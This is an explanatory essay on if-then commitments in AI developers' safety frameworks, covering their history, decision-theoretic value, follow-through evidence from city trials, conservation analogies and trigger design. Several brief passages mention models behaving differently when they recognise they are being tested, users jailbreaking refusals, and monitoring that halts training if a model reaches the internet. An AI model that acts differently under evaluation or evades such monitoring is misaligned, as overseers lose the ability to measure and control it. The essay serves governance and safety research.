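# If-then commitments as a way to decide in advance what AI research will change

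## What an if-then commitment is and where the idea came from

An if-then commitment is a statement, made in advance, that a specified finding about an AI system will lead to a specified action. For example, a company might promise that if tests show its new model can help an amateur build a biological weapon, it will not release the model until it has safeguards that reliably block such help. AI developers have published such commitments since September 2023, mostly as voluntary policies, though a regulator could impose the same rule by law. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), a review of the evidence on AI risk by international experts, lists them among the methods for reducing that risk, alongside access controls and continuous monitoring.

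If-then commitments appeal to researchers because a sound finding can still change nothing if nobody said beforehand what it would change. A team might spend a year showing that novices with access to a certain model complete a difficult laboratory procedure more often than novices who have only a search engine. The developer could reply that the procedure is not much like building a weapon, that rival models help just as much, or that a filter due next month will solve the problem. Any of these answers might be right, but the developer is choosing among them after seeing the result, when the model has a launch date and the developer knows what it would lose by acting. The team also could not have designed its study to address objections that no one had yet raised.

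With a commitment, people have that argument before the result is in. Holden Karnofsky helped develop the idea in 2023. In a 2024 primer for the Carnegie Endowment, a foreign-policy research institute, he wrote that once a commitment exists, test designers have a definite question to answer, which is whether a given model is close to the capability that calls for action.

### Evaluations and safety frameworks

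A promise of this sort needs a test that can show whether its condition holds, and a document that ties somebody to it.

The tests are called evaluations, and they measure what an AI model can do or tends to do. The cheapest are sets of questions with known answers. Others give the model a task, such as a piece of software engineering, and record whether it succeeds. In red-teaming, testers act as adversaries and look for ways around the model's restrictions. In a human uplift trial, some people attempt a task with the model's help while a control group attempts it without. Anthropic, the developer of the Claude models, ran such a trial for Claude 3 and found that a version without safeguards gave people a minor gain in accuracy and saved them some time, compared with internet search alone. In its report on the model, which the Carnegie Endowment primer quotes at length, Anthropic wrote that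 it could not define a strict pass mark with confidence. It therefore made a small if-then commitment, setting a low pass mark and deciding that a pass would lead only to discussion with experts and a close reading of transcripts.

The *International AI Safety Report 2026* notes two well-known weaknesses of evaluations. Models increasingly recognise when they are being tested and may behave differently, and once most models score near the top on a question set, it no longer distinguishes between them.

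A safety framework is a developer's published policy on how it will test its most advanced models for severe risks and what it will do about the results. Examples are Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy, OpenAI's Preparedness Framework, and Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework. Most frameworks cover chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons, cyberattacks, and AI that acts or does AI research on its own. They also include things like testing schedules and reporting lines, but the if-then commitments are the part that bears on decisions. Under the second version of OpenAI's framework, if a capability is rated "High", the company must have safeguards and security controls, and if it is rated "Critical", the company must halt further development until its protections meet a stricter standard.

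### The parts of a commitment

A complete commitment has six parts. The trigger, or the "if", is the finding that calls for action. Developers usually state it as a capability threshold, which is something a model can do. The test is the evaluation that provides evidence on whether the trigger has been met. The agreed response, or the "then", is an action such as adding safeguards, delaying or pausing. The commitment should also name the person or body that decides whether a finding meets the trigger, because the evidence will rarely be clear. An escape clause releases the developer in stated circumstances, usually when competitors do not keep to a similar promise. A revision rule governs how the developer may change the other parts.

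An if-then commitment can easily leave unclear who decides. The chip maker NVIDIA is fairly explicit. Under its framework, approval comes from a business unit leader at the second-highest risk score and from an independent committee at the highest. Reviewers for the Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2026), which grades developers on their safety practices, found it unclear which body inside Google DeepMind could halt a release independently of the company's executives. They also wanted OpenAI to end its leaders' power to override an internal Safety Advisory Group.

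Escape clauses vary in how much they require of a developer. METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, set out a demanding one in *Responsible Scaling Policies (RSPs)* (2023), which proposed such policies. A developer that continues because its rivals are continuing must first exhaust other ways of reducing the danger, then tell its employees, its board and state authorities that its work is no longer safe. METR also asked that developers not change their policies in a rushed or opaque way. Revisions have been frequent since then. METR's index of these policies, *Published company policies*, shows nine versions of Anthropic's since 2023.

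### Karnofsky's example: a model that can advise a novice

In the Carnegie Endowment primer, Karnofsky gives the general formula as "If an AI model has capability X, risk mitigations Y must be in place". If the mitigations are not ready in time, the developer delays development or release. The primer works through one case in detail.

Few people have the expertise to make a chemical or biological weapon that could kill on a large scale, and even fewer of them want to. A model that could replace an expert adviser would make that expertise available to any determined user. Karnofsky therefore sets the trigger at a model that could interactively advise a malicious novice well enough to give them a substantial chance of producing and releasing a catastrophically damaging weapon. Footnotes give rough numbers for the novice's means and for "substantial".

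If a model reaches that point, the developer must apply two safeguards. It may release the model only in ways that reliably prevent determined users from getting the advice, and it may store the model only where terrorists would be highly unlikely to obtain its weights, the numbers that training produces and that make up the model. Both safeguards are needed. Developers train models to refuse dangerous requests, but in 2024 users could still "jailbreak" them, using certain patterns of dialogue to get around the refusals. Anyone who holds the weights can undo the refusal training altogether, so making a model jailbreak-proof would not prevent misuse if its weights leaked. To check the safeguards on release, a developer can have a red team try to break them and accept them only if the team fails. For security, Karnofsky points to guidelines from RAND, a research organisation, which match levels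 of protection to different kinds of thief.

If the safeguards are not ready, the developer should not release the model, or even store it, until they are. Karnofsky expects this to mean, in practice, pausing development once there are warning signs that a model is approaching the trigger. The possibility of delay makes the safeguards urgent inside a company. A developer that expects the capability to arrive in two years knows what its security and safeguards teams must finish by then, and what it loses if they are late.

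The most direct test for the trigger would be to give novices the model and see whether they produce a weapon, but nobody should run that experiment. Karnofsky describes a series of less demanding substitutes. Researchers can give novices harmless laboratory tasks of comparable difficulty. They can have a human expert play the part of a future model, to learn where expert help makes the most difference, and build quicker tests from the transcripts. Or they can quiz the model on chemistry and biology, which was the usual practice in 2024. A model that does badly on the quiz is probably far from the trigger, but one that does well may or may not be near it. The quick tests are therefore reassuring only as long as models fail them, and Anthropic (2026) reports that by February 2026 its models were passing most of the biology tests it could run quickly. Karnofsky (2024) had prepared for this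 in *A Sketch of Potential Tripwire Capabilities for AI* by proposing that each trigger come with the hardest evaluation anyone could practically run. Designers could then justify a quicker test by arguing that a model that fails it would also fail the hard one.

If-then commitments do not suit every danger. If a quick and cheap measure removes a risk, a developer can apply it immediately, without a conditional commitment. Harms that build up through many small incidents may be too hard to foresee, and Karnofsky thinks people may handle them best by watching and reacting.

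### Why people who disagree about the danger can accept the same conditional

Some people expect models with this capability imminently, and others expect them in the distant future or never. Both groups can sign the same commitment because the first expects it to lead to serious safeguards soon, while the second expects it to lead to little beyond the cost of running evaluations. METR deliberately pitched its proposal both to people who want a moratorium on AI development and to people who think it is too early to worry.

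Let *p* be the chance that some model reaches the trigger in the next few years. The two camps' estimates of *p* may differ by a factor of a hundred. But *p* has no bearing on whether strong safeguards would be worth the burden in a model that really could coach a novice to mass murder, because that question assumes the trigger has already been reached.

This works only if the tests are good, as METR openly stated. If a test misses the capability, the people who were worried don't get the safeguards they wanted, and if it keeps raising false alarms, the sceptics have to accept safeguards nobody needed. Imperfect tests also revive the original disagreement, because someone with a low *p* will suspect that any given alarm is false, while someone with a high *p* will put little trust in a test that finds nothing. The parties therefore agree on what should follow from a clear finding, but they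 may still fight over an unclear one.

Not everyone supports if-then commitments. Karnofsky concedes in the Carnegie Endowment primer that testers will probably never be able to rule out a dangerous capability completely, so people who think the risks are huge and imminent may find the approach too lax. Others doubt that anyone can usefully weigh the costs and benefits of an innovation ahead of time. METR amended its proposal a month after publication, when readers worried that people would take it as an argument that conditional pauses are a good substitute for an immediate, worldwide pause.

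### From METR's proposal to the Seoul commitments

METR, then named ARC Evals, published the proposal on 26 September 2023. It credited much of the intellectual content to Paul Christiano, an AI alignment researcher, and thanked Karnofsky and Chris Painter for help with the framing. METR argued that a developer should say which observations would make it unsafe to continue, which protections it relies on, how its tests would catch early warnings, whether it is prepared to pause, and how outsiders could tell that it was keeping its commitments. Earlier that month, Anthropic had announced its first such policy, the *Responsible Scaling Policy*, and described its commitments as in the spirit of the framework that Christiano and ARC Evals were developing. Anthropic arranged them in "AI Safety Levels", loosely modelled on the biosafety levels that govern laboratories, with stricter safeguards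 at each level.

OpenAI followed with a trial version of its Preparedness Framework in December 2023, and Google DeepMind had published its own framework by mid-2024. Google DeepMind's first version had triggers but left the company to choose the safeguards case by case, so the "then" part of each commitment was still unspecified.

The practice existed before the name. METR and Anthropic wrote about "responsible scaling", while Karnofsky's September 2024 primer used "if-then commitments" for any commitment of this general form, regardless of who makes or enforces it. In the acknowledgements, Karnofsky credits the phrase to an earlier paper.

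*Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, a post by Karnofsky, who was an Anthropic employee by 2026, looks back on three original aims. It gives Karnofsky's own views, not METR's. The first aim was to create pressure to build safeguards. If company policy requires a safeguard before a model can be trained or launched, people who want the launch will want the safeguard finished. The second was to test practices that regulation could later use. Companies could adopt policies quickly, outsiders could criticise and compare them, and lawmakers could then draw on the practices that worked and the people who had run them. METR described voluntary commitments as a first step and never expected them to be enough on their own. The third aim was to build shared knowledge of risk. A developer whose model reached a threshold would have evidence to show other companies and governments, and could urge them to act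 too. This aim depends most on research because it needs findings that outsiders will accept. When Anthropic announced a revision of its policy in 2026, it judged that this aim had mostly not been met.

The idea spread beyond its three early adopters on 21 May 2024, at a summit of governments and AI companies in Seoul. Sixteen companies, from the United States, China, the Middle East and Europe among other places, signed the Frontier AI Safety Commitments there, according to the UK government's *New commitment to deepen work on severe AI risks*. Each agreed to set thresholds at which severe risks would be intolerable unless adequately mitigated, and to spell out what it would do if a model reached them. If no mitigation could keep the risk below the threshold, the signatories undertook "not to develop or deploy a model or system at all". The Seoul text sets no thresholds itself. Instead,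 each company promised to write its own if-then commitments before the next summit, in France in early 2025, with input from its home government "as appropriate".

Four more companies signed later. *Frontier Safety Policies for AI Emergency Preparedness in China* (2025) recorded that eight of the twenty signatories, including all three Chinese ones, still had no framework in November 2025.

### How many developers have one

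The latest full count, in the December 2025 version of METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2024), lists twelve companies with frontier safety frameworks: Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Magic, Naver, Meta, G42, Cohere, Microsoft, Amazon, xAI and NVIDIA. The Future of Life Institute graded nine leading developers in July 2026 and found frameworks at five of them, all on METR's list. It urged the other four (Z.ai, Alibaba Cloud, DeepSeek and Mistral) to publish one. Publishing a framework is no longer wholly voluntary for the largest developers. *Trust but Verify* (Singer, Ziosi and colleagues, 2026) explains that California now requires one and that its law has inspired similar laws in New York and Illinois.

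Having a framework and having made an if-then commitment are different things, however. METR checked which elements each of the twelve contained:

| Part of a commitment | Element METR looked for | Frameworks with it, of 12 |
|---|---|---|
| Trigger | Capability thresholds | 9 |
| Test | Stated timing or frequency of evaluations | 9 |
| Test | Effort to draw out a model's full capability | 7 |
| Agreed response | Safeguards on deployment | 12 |
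| Agreed response | Security for model weights | 11 |
| Agreed response | Conditions for halting deployment | 9 |
| Agreed response | Conditions for halting development | 8 |
| Decider and oversight | Accountability | 12 |
| Rule for revision | Policy on updates | 12 |

All twelve developers promised safeguards and some form of oversight, but only six (Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Meta, G42 and Microsoft) combined capability thresholds with conditions for halting both deployment and development. Even that count is generous, since it records only whether each element is present. Stelling, Murray and colleagues (2025) scored the same twelve developers' frameworks on 65 criteria in *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks*. They found commitments so vague that a reader would struggle to predict what a company would decide, or to tell afterwards whether it had done what it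 promised.

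## What a study is worth with and without an agreed response

We can't say what producing a finding is worth unless we can predict what a developer will do with it. Decision theorists measure a study's worth by its value of information, which is how much learning the result before deciding is expected to improve the decision. In 1961, Howard Raiffa and Robert Schlaifer worked out how to calculate this for a study of a given design, and health economists now use their method to judge which clinical trials deserve funding. The standard calculation assumes that somebody will act on the result, and an if-then commitment is an attempt to make that assumption true.

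### The formula, and the same formula with a rule

Suppose a developer must choose an action *a*, such as releasing a model or holding it back. How well the action turns out depends on something the developer does not know, θ, which here is whether the model is dangerous. Write *U*(*a*, θ) for the value of the outcome, and *X* for the result of a study that the developer could run first. The expected value of sample information, or EVSI, is

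EVSI = E[ max over *a* of E( *U*(*a*, θ) given *X* ) ] − max over *a* of E[ *U*(*a*, θ) ]

The last term is the value the developer can expect if it picks the best action given what it knows now. In the term before it, the developer sees the study's result, updates its beliefs and picks the best action for that result. The outer expectation averages over all the results the study might produce, because nobody knows the result when deciding whether to run it. If no possible result would change the choice, the two terms are equal and the study is worth nothing to this decision.

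The formula describes an ideal decision-maker. It assumes that people carry out the recommended action immediately and completely, as Heath (2021) points out in *Calculating Expected Value of Sample Information Adjusting for Imperfect Implementation*. It also assumes that the decision-maker uses the same prior beliefs and model to plan the study and analyse the data, according to *Evaluating the relative contribution of data sources in a Bayesian analysis* (2020). An outside research team and a company's executives are unlikely to share the same prior beliefs and model.

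Now replace the free choice with a rule δ, fixed in advance, that assigns an action δ(*X*) to every result:

Value of the study under the rule = E[ *U*(δ(*X*), θ) ] − max over *a* of E[ *U*(*a*, θ) ]

The value of a study under an agreed rule can never exceed the EVSI. For any single result, the ideal decision-maker chooses the action with the highest expected value. The rule's action comes from the same list, so it can at best be equally good, and the same is true on average. *Value of Information under Imprecise Probabilities* (Iskandar, 2026) defines the value of deciding with information as the best that any policy can achieve, where a policy is a map from results to actions. An if-then commitment is one such policy, so it cannot do better. The EVSI also cannot fall below zero, since a free decision-maker can always act as it would have without the study. But someone bound by a rule has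 to act even on a result that does not justify the action, so running the study can leave them worse off.

A commitment therefore adds nothing for a decision-maker who would weigh every result correctly and act on it in time. Its value depends on how far the real decision-maker falls short of that standard. This leaves out what the commitment does before any result arrives, such as getting safeguards built, and the wider trade-off between commitment and flexibility.

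We can summarize the shortfall by follow-through, the probability that a decision-maker takes the action a finding warrants. Suppose the developer does what the rule prescribes with probability *f*, and otherwise does what it would have done without the study. The study is then worth *f* times its value under the rule. If *f* varies with the result, the study's value is the average, across results, of the gain from acting on each result times the follow-through for that result. Heath does this calculation for medicine, where the counterpart of *f* is the share of patients who get each treatment after the evidence is available.

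### A worked example

In this illustrative example, a developer believes there is a 5% chance that its new model is dangerous. It loses 100 units if it releases a dangerous model, nothing if it releases a safe one, and 10 if it holds back any model. Holding the model back therefore has the lower expected loss only when the probability of danger is above 10%. Without a study, the probability stays at 5%, so the developer releases the model and expects to lose 5 units.

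An evaluation is available that catches 80% of dangerous models and wrongly flags 10% of safe ones. Among 1,000 such models the results would be:

| | Flagged | Not flagged | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dangerous | 40 | 10 | 50 |
| Safe | 95 | 855 | 950 |
| Total | 135 | 865 | 1,000 |

Most flags are false alarms, but a flag still raises the probability of danger from 5% to 40 in 135, or 29.6%, well above the 10% at which holding becomes the better choice. The best policy is therefore to hold flagged models and release the rest. Holding 135 models costs 1,350 and releasing the 10 dangerous models that were not flagged costs 1,000, for a total of 2,350, compared with 5,000 without evaluation. The study therefore saves 2,650, which makes it worth 2.65 per model. A commitment to hold every flagged model, if the developer keeps it, is also worth 2.65 per model, because the rule here matches the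 best policy.

With 30% follow-through, the study is worth 0.80. If a commitment raises follow-through to 90%, the study's value triples to 2.39 without any improvement to the test.

A researcher with a limited budget might ask whether to spend it on a better test or on getting an agreed response. Health economists have a framework for this. *What methods are currently available for incorporating implementation considerations*, a review of the field, credits Fenwick and colleagues with first weighing the value of more information against the value of better implementation. Their comparison, adapted to the example, looks like this:

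| Test | 30% follow-through | 90% | 100% |
|---|---|---|---|
| Catches 40% of dangerous models, flags 5% of safe ones | 0.40 | 1.19 | 1.33 |
| Catches 80%, flags 10% | 0.80 | 2.39 | 2.65 |
| Perfect | 1.35 | 4.05 | 4.50 |

If a developer acts on the result 30% of the time, even a perfect test is worth 1.35, less than the existing imperfect test would be worth to a developer that usually acted on it.

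The top row shows how a commitment can undermine itself. Assessors who know that a flag will stop a launch may come under pressure not to raise one. Suppose this pressure halves the number of flags, so that assessors flag 40% of dangerous models and 5% of safe ones. At full follow-through, the study is then worth 1.33, half its value without the pressure. The loss would be hard to notice because the probability that a flagged model is dangerous stays at 29.6%, so an outsider who checked only flagged models would see no change. If the pressure suppressed two of every three flags, a commitment that raised follow-through from 30% to 90% would gain nothing.

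A delayed response can reduce a study's value by more than the share of harm it fails to prevent. *Subcategorizing the Expected Value of Perfect Implementation* (Johannesen, Janzon and colleagues, 2020) divides the losses from poor implementation of medical technologies into those from slow, low and delayed uptake. In the example, suppose the developer releases every flagged model and withdraws it after half the harm has happened, and that withdrawal costs as much as holding back would have. The study then keeps only a quarter of its value, 0.65, because the developer bears the full cost of the response and gets half the benefit. If two-thirds of the harm comes before the withdrawal, acting is no better than doing nothing.

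A decision-maker can also dismiss a finding by asking for more certainty than the stakes warrant. In Heath's example, a new treatment already looks better than standard care by about $5,600 a patient, with a 57% chance of being more cost-effective. Doctors worried about side effects do not use it, and Heath assumes that they will start only when that chance passes 60%, and then gradually. Similarly, a developer that insisted on better-than-even odds of danger before holding a model back would never act on a flag that implied a 29.6% chance. The study would be worth nothing to that developer, even though the stakes justify acting at 10%. The researchers could try to persuade it with stronger evidence, and in Heath's example much of a study's value comes from persuading doctors to adopt what was already the better treatment. An agreed response instead fixes the standard of proof before anyone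 has a reason to raise it.

#### When obeying the rule does harm

Suppose the loss from holding a model back is 40 instead of 10, perhaps because the model would have done a great deal of good or because a less careful rival takes its customers. A flagged model's 29.6% chance of being dangerous no longer justifies holding it, so an ideal decision-maker would release flagged models too, and the study would be worth zero. A developer that keeps its promise holds them anyway. It loses 5,400 on the 135 flagged models and 1,000 on the dangerous ones the test missed, for a total of 6,400, against 5,000 with no test. The study is now worth minus 1.4, and its value falls as follow-through rises. The rule breaks even when the loss from holding a model is 29.6, so the people who write a commitment need a fair estimate of that loss.

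They also need some idea of how likely danger is, which is what the parties to a commitment disagree about. For any probability of danger *p* up to 10%, obeying the original rule is worth 73*p* − 1. The study is therefore worth 6.3 to someone who puts *p* at 10%, but minus 0.27 to someone who puts it at 1%, because for the second person a flag raises the probability of danger to only 7.5%. Iskandar recommends computing the value across the whole range of probabilities that the evidence allows, and calls a conclusion assumption-dependent if the research is justified at some of them but not at others. The rule in the example is assumption-dependent, so a sceptic who accepts the commitment in principle would still have good reason to refuse this test as the trigger. Fewer false alarms would win the sceptic over. If the test flagged 2% of safe models instead of 10%, obeying the rule would be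 worth 0.52 even at a *p* of 1%.

### Trials run with US city governments

The example assumes 30% follow-through when nobody has agreed on a response. Real figures are scarce because few organisations record what happens after a study ends. One of the best sets comes from the North American office of the Behavioural Insights Team, which helps governments test small changes to letters and emails. Between 2015 and 2019 it ran 73 randomised trials with 67 departments in 30 US cities. In one trial, the control group got the city's usual letter about an unpaid traffic fine, the treatment group got a simplified letter, and the researchers counted who paid within three months.

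Starting in March 2021, DellaVigna, Kim and Linos went back to every department and asked what it was now sending, as they report in *Bottlenecks for Evidence Adoption* (2024). They got answers for all 73 trials. Cities had adopted a tested change in 20 of them, or 27%.

Conditions for adoption were good. The changes were cheap, the cities had settled legal and political objections before the trials began, and the staff who would have to adopt a change had helped to design it. Forgetting does not seem to explain the result either, since 14 of the 15 staff contacts who brought up the findings years later remembered them correctly.

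Yet the findings made little difference to what cities did. They adopted 30% of the changes with a positive and statistically significant effect, 25% of those with a positive effect that was not significant, and 25% of those with no effect or a negative one. Only the 30% counts as follow-through in the sense used here, because a city that adopts a change that showed no benefit in its own trial is not acting on the trial. Adoption rose from 17% for changes with effects in the bottom third to 38% for those in the top third, but a difference of that size could be chance in a sample this small.

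Whether the city had already been sending the letter before the trial did predict adoption. Cities adopted the change in 14 of 21 cases (67%) when they had already been sending the letter, and in 6 of 52 (12%) when the letter was new. The gap remained in comparisons within the same city and after controlling for many other factors. The 118 researchers, nudge-unit staff and others who had forecast the results expected, on average, a gap of 11 percentage points, but the actual gap was 55.

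DellaVigna and colleagues attribute this to organisational inertia. A city that sends a tax reminder every year has to decide the wording each time. A letter created for a trial has no next mailing planned, and in the new-letter trials without adoption the city sent nothing afterwards. Where a letter was already going out, evidence did affect adoption. Cities adopted 90% of the changes with significant effects and 45% of the others, though those percentages rest on only 21 trials. Across all 73 trials, the changes that cities adopted improved the targeted outcomes by an average of 0.89 percentage points. The average gain would have been 2.70 points if cities had adopted every change with a positive effect.

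The researchers also asked city officials what would help them adopt a successful change. Officials ranked priority from decision-makers highest, and stronger evidence and reminders lowest. That fits the second table above, where a better test adds little if nobody will act on the result.

The 27% adoption rate does not carry over to AI, because adoption rates vary with the setting. DellaVigna and colleagues list two other studies that each followed many interventions. In one, 24% of development projects grew to reach more than a million people, and in the other, 54% of Chinese regional policy experiments went national. Follow-through should be lower for an AI developer than for a city in one respect, because a developer that holds back a model gives up revenue and perhaps its lead, whereas no official lost money by sending a clearer letter. But evidence that a model could help someone kill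 thousands of people will reach the chief executive, unlike a trial of parking reminders, and that attention should make follow-through higher.

The finding about existing letters seems to apply more readily to AI. A developer decides whether to launch a model several times a year. An evaluation that feeds into that decision resembles the letter that was going out anyway, while an academic study that appears between launches, with no meeting where anyone must respond to it, resembles the new letter. If the analogy holds, an agreed response will work best when it is attached to a decision the company has to make anyway.

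The study did not compare cities that had promised to adopt a successful change with cities that had not, so it offers no direct evidence that commitments raise follow-through. DellaVigna and colleagues conjecture that private firms show the same inertia with their own experiments, and that only software that automatically switches to the winning version would remove it. An if-then commitment is weaker than such software because people still have to carry it out.

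### A bat, a parrot and the case for triggers

A city that waits a year to improve a letter loses a year's benefit but can still improve it later. Some conservationists have argued for agreeing on triggers in advance because they often can't act later if they wait.

The Christmas Island pipistrelle was a bat that lived only on Christmas Island, an Australian territory in the Indian Ocean. It was common until 1984. Surveys in 1994 and 1998 showed a marked decline, and from 2004 scientists monitored it intensively, following the official recovery plan. By 2006 they knew that numbers had fallen by more than 80% since 1994, and they urged the environment minister to capture the remaining bats for breeding. The government funded more research instead. In January 2009, with perhaps 20 bats left, researchers warned that the species would be gone by June without an emergency rescue. The minister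 recommended a trial of captive care on a similar species, although people had known how to keep such bats for forty years, and set up an expert group. The group recommended capture on 28 June, and the government agreed on 1 July. In August the rescuers found only one bat and could not catch it. A detector last recorded its call on 26 August 2009.

Martin, Nally and colleagues (2012) tell this history in *Acting fast helps avoid extinction* and conclude that the species "was monitored to extinction". They list four options that were open in 2006: start breeding at once, keep working on the threats, give up explicitly and spend the money on other species, or put off the decision. They think giving up explicitly might have been defensible, but the government in effect put off the decision without ever choosing to.

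Martin and colleagues compare the bat with the orange-bellied parrot, another Australian species in long decline from causes that nobody fully understood. In March 2010, an analysis of monitoring data showed that the parrot would probably die out in the wild within three to five years. Its recovery team decided to strengthen the captive population and began work within a day. The team had an action plan in three weeks and took 21 more young birds into captivity the next breeding season. Both species had recovery plans that called for monitoring and research, but only the parrot's plan also set out specific actions to take as a result. Martin and colleagues recommend that every recovery plan specify triggers that turn monitoring into action, and that institutions be held accountable for acting on them.

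A comparison of two species cannot show that the plan made the difference. The parrot already had a recovery team, which dated from 1983 and included government agencies, and a captive population of about 170 birds, so its rescuers were expanding an effort that already worked. The parrot is also brightly coloured and popular. Martin and colleagues, several of whom had helped to manage these species, stress leadership as much as triggers, and acknowledge that the bat may have been beyond saving. The comparison supports the narrower claim that many years of good monitoring do not produce a decision by themselves.

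*Choosing optimal trigger points for ex situ, in toto conservation* (Brown, Tambyah and colleagues, 2022) gives two reasons for setting triggers early. Managers can weigh costs, benefits and uncertainties before they have to decide, and they are less likely to back away from a hard choice because of political pressure or a gradually lowered idea of what is normal. The researchers then calculated when managers should take a whole declining population into captivity. In their model, the estimated chance that protection in the wild will ever work falls with each year that it fails, while a rescue into captivity is assumed to have a 75% chance of success. Under this model, managers should begin the rescue once they can expect less from waiting than from acting.

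With the historical counts as input, the model would have triggered capture of the pipistrelle six years before it vanished. It would also have triggered capture of every northern hairy-nosed wombat in 1985, the year the wombats began to recover in the wild. That would have been a false alarm with an expensive response, like the AI models held back at a loss of 40. The response itself can also do harm. In 1924, South Australian scientists tried to capture the last 14 known toolache wallabies and accidentally killed ten, and the species was extinct by 1939. Brown and colleagues conclude that people should set triggers in advance but keep them adaptive, because the right moment to act depends on what managers have learned as well as how many animals remain.

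Some conservation programmes already work this way. *Strategic Adaptive Management for Transparency, Accountability and Learning* reviews more than 25 years of practice with "thresholds of potential concern", upper and lower limits for an ecological indicator that researchers, managers and local people drew up together. Programmes monitored and audited these thresholds and revised them as knowledge improved. *A road map for designing and implementing a biological monitoring program* adds that monitoring against a threshold is appropriate when people already know well what the planned action will do. Managers of a grassland can agree to burn or mow once shrubs cover a certain share of it, because they know that both set shrubs back.

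By that standard, some responses to a dangerous AI model suit a fixed trigger better than others. Keeping a model unreleased reliably stops the public from misusing it, as long as nobody steals it. A new filter might not stop determined users, so a promise to add one also needs a test of whether the filter works.

In both the bat's case and the AI case, more research can easily take the place of a decision, and waiting can rule out the remedy, since a developer that has published a model's weights cannot recall them. The AI case looks harder in two other ways. A developer gains from a launch, whereas the Australian government gained nothing from the loss of a bat. And in 2006 the people responsible could hardly dispute that the bats were disappearing, because surveyors could count them, whereas a developer can dispute whether evaluation results show the dangerous capability at all. How easily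 it can do so depends on how the trigger was written.

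## Writing the trigger so that a study can answer it

A trigger can describe a model's capability, the harm that would follow if people had the model, or an observable event. This choice determines what researchers would have to show before a developer must act.

| The trigger describes | Example | Evidence it demands |
|---|---|---|
| A capability | The model can find and exploit software flaws without help | A test of the model, with a serious effort to draw out its best performance |
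| Expected harm | The model adds severely to the harm expected from cyberattacks | The same test, plus estimates of how many people would attack, how often they would succeed, what damage they would do, and what would have happened without the model |
| An observed event | A company's AI progress has sped up far beyond its past rate | Records of what happened, and some way to tell what caused it |

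Researchers can test for a capability in a laboratory, but a positive result doesn't show how much damage anyone would do with it. Expected harm is closer to what people worry about, but it also depends on attackers and defenders, so no test of the model alone can establish it. An observed event requires the least inference but may come too late. Waiting for one makes sense if the event is an early warning and the response is quick. For instance, OpenAI trains its most advanced models without an internet connection, and the work stops automatically if monitoring detects that a model has reached the internet anyway, according to a Japanese news report, 日本時事新聞's *OpenAI、開発中AIの安全策を3段階で公表 訓練はネット遮断、停止は35秒以内* (2026).

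METR compared twelve frameworks and found capability thresholds in nine. Some frameworks, such as Amazon's and xAI's, have thresholds but no conditions for halting development. Naver's has conditions for halting deployment and NVIDIA's has conditions for halting development, but METR found no capability thresholds in either. Cohere's has neither thresholds nor conditions for halting. The thresholds also vary in form. xAI and Magic rely heavily on benchmark scores, while Microsoft deliberately keeps its thresholds qualitative for flexibility.

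### A worry with numbers attached

No experiment can settle the worry that AI might help terrorists build weapons of mass destruction. Karnofsky's version, in the footnotes to the Carnegie Endowment primer, is much closer to a research question. In it, the person seeking help has a college education but no deep relevant expertise, and has perhaps $50,000 and six months. The trigger is met if the model gives this person a better than 10% chance of producing and releasing the weapon.

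A researcher now knows whom to recruit, what to give them and when to stop. The 10% also determines how many people the study needs. Suppose the experiment could be run safely. If the true success rate were 10%, eight participants would all fail 43% of the time, so eight failures would prove little. With 29 participants, that would happen less than 5% of the time, so 29 failures would be fair evidence that the rate is below 10%. If one participant succeeded, the study would need 46 people to support the same conclusion. If Karnofsky had written 1% instead of 10%, the study would need 299 people, even if all of them failed. At $50,000 per participant, the 29-person study would cost $1.45 million in project money.

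The footnotes leave open how much damage counts as catastrophic. In the later paper on tripwires, Karnofsky looked for threats with a nontrivial likelihood of more than $100 billion in damage, or a substantial likelihood of more than $10 billion.

The trigger must also specify which tools the control group may use. OpenAI's biology threshold uses the tools available in 2021 as its baseline, and Google DeepMind's uses a world without generative AI. Either control group could use a search engine but not a chatbot. If a developer instead compared its new model with rival models already on sale, the measured difference might shrink every year even as novices with access to any of these models became more dangerous.

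### What each cheaper test gives up

The most direct test of this trigger would have novices try to make a real weapon, which nobody should do. Lawrence Livermore Laboratory once ran a partial version, the Nth Country Experiment, which Karnofsky cites as a precedent. The laboratory challenged physicists fresh from their PhDs to design a nuclear weapon without access to classified information. It could stop at a design because that was the part it wanted to know about. For biological weapons, much of the difficulty lies in the practical work, so researchers need substitutes for that work too.

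The closest substitute is a set of harmless laboratory tasks, but researchers then have to argue that these are as hard as the dangerous ones. They also learn little about whether a novice could obtain restricted materials unnoticed, or complete a months-long project in which each step depends on the one before. Even these studies are slow and expensive.

A study that uses a human expert in place of the model does not apply directly to any particular model, but it does test whether expert help is enough for novices to succeed. If novices who can consult an expert still fail, a model that only matches the expert probably does not meet the trigger.

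Testers could build a quicker test from the transcripts of such a study. They might show a model a photo of a participant's half-finished work, ask what has gone wrong, and compare its answer with the expert's. This test doesn't measure whether a novice would know when to ask or could act on the reply. An ordinary knowledge quiz doesn't measure that either, and it also leaves out the practical problem.

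Failing a quiz is reassuring only if the model would also fail the hardest test that anyone can practically run, which Karnofsky calls a "limit eval". Poor prompting undermines that reasoning because it can make a capable model fail an easy test. A model that has memorised the answers may also pass without having the ability being tested.

Karnofsky also proposes that developers stop testing once a model does well on the limit eval. The model may still lack the capability, but there is no practical way left to check, so the developer should assume a strong possibility that the model has it and act on that assumption. Without this rule, a developer could respond to every pass by asking for a harder test.

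### Alarms that go off early

Developers train models in large steps, and testing takes time, so a model could go from harmless to dangerous between two tests. To guard against this, a developer can set the trigger below the level of capability it considers dangerous.

Anthropic's first policy had an explicit margin, which the Carnegie Endowment primer quotes. Anthropic measured progress in "effective compute", roughly the computing power that goes into training, adjusted for better methods. It planned to test at every fourfold increase and aimed for a sixfold safety buffer. If the alarm goes off at 1 unit of effective compute, danger begins at 6. A model tested just below 1 doesn't set off the alarm. The next test, just below 4, does, and the model would still need about 1.5 times as much effective compute to become dangerous. If Anthropic tested only at every eightfold increase, a model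 could go from below 1 to beyond 6 without a test. The buffer therefore has to be larger than the interval between tests. It also has to cover any gains after training from better prompts and tools, which add no compute.

Google's *Frontier Safety Framework* (2026) ties the margin to the testing schedule instead. Google sets "alert thresholds" that should flag a model if it might reach a critical level before the next full assessment, and may test more often or adjust the thresholds if progress speeds up. When a model reaches an alert threshold, Google must assess how close it is to the critical level. If Google judges the model still distant and the risk acceptable, its response may include moving the alert threshold. False alarms therefore cause little disruption, unlike those in the worked example above, where every flag stopped a release. But an alert alone does not commit Google to any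 safeguard, so the decision to apply one still depends on a later judgement.

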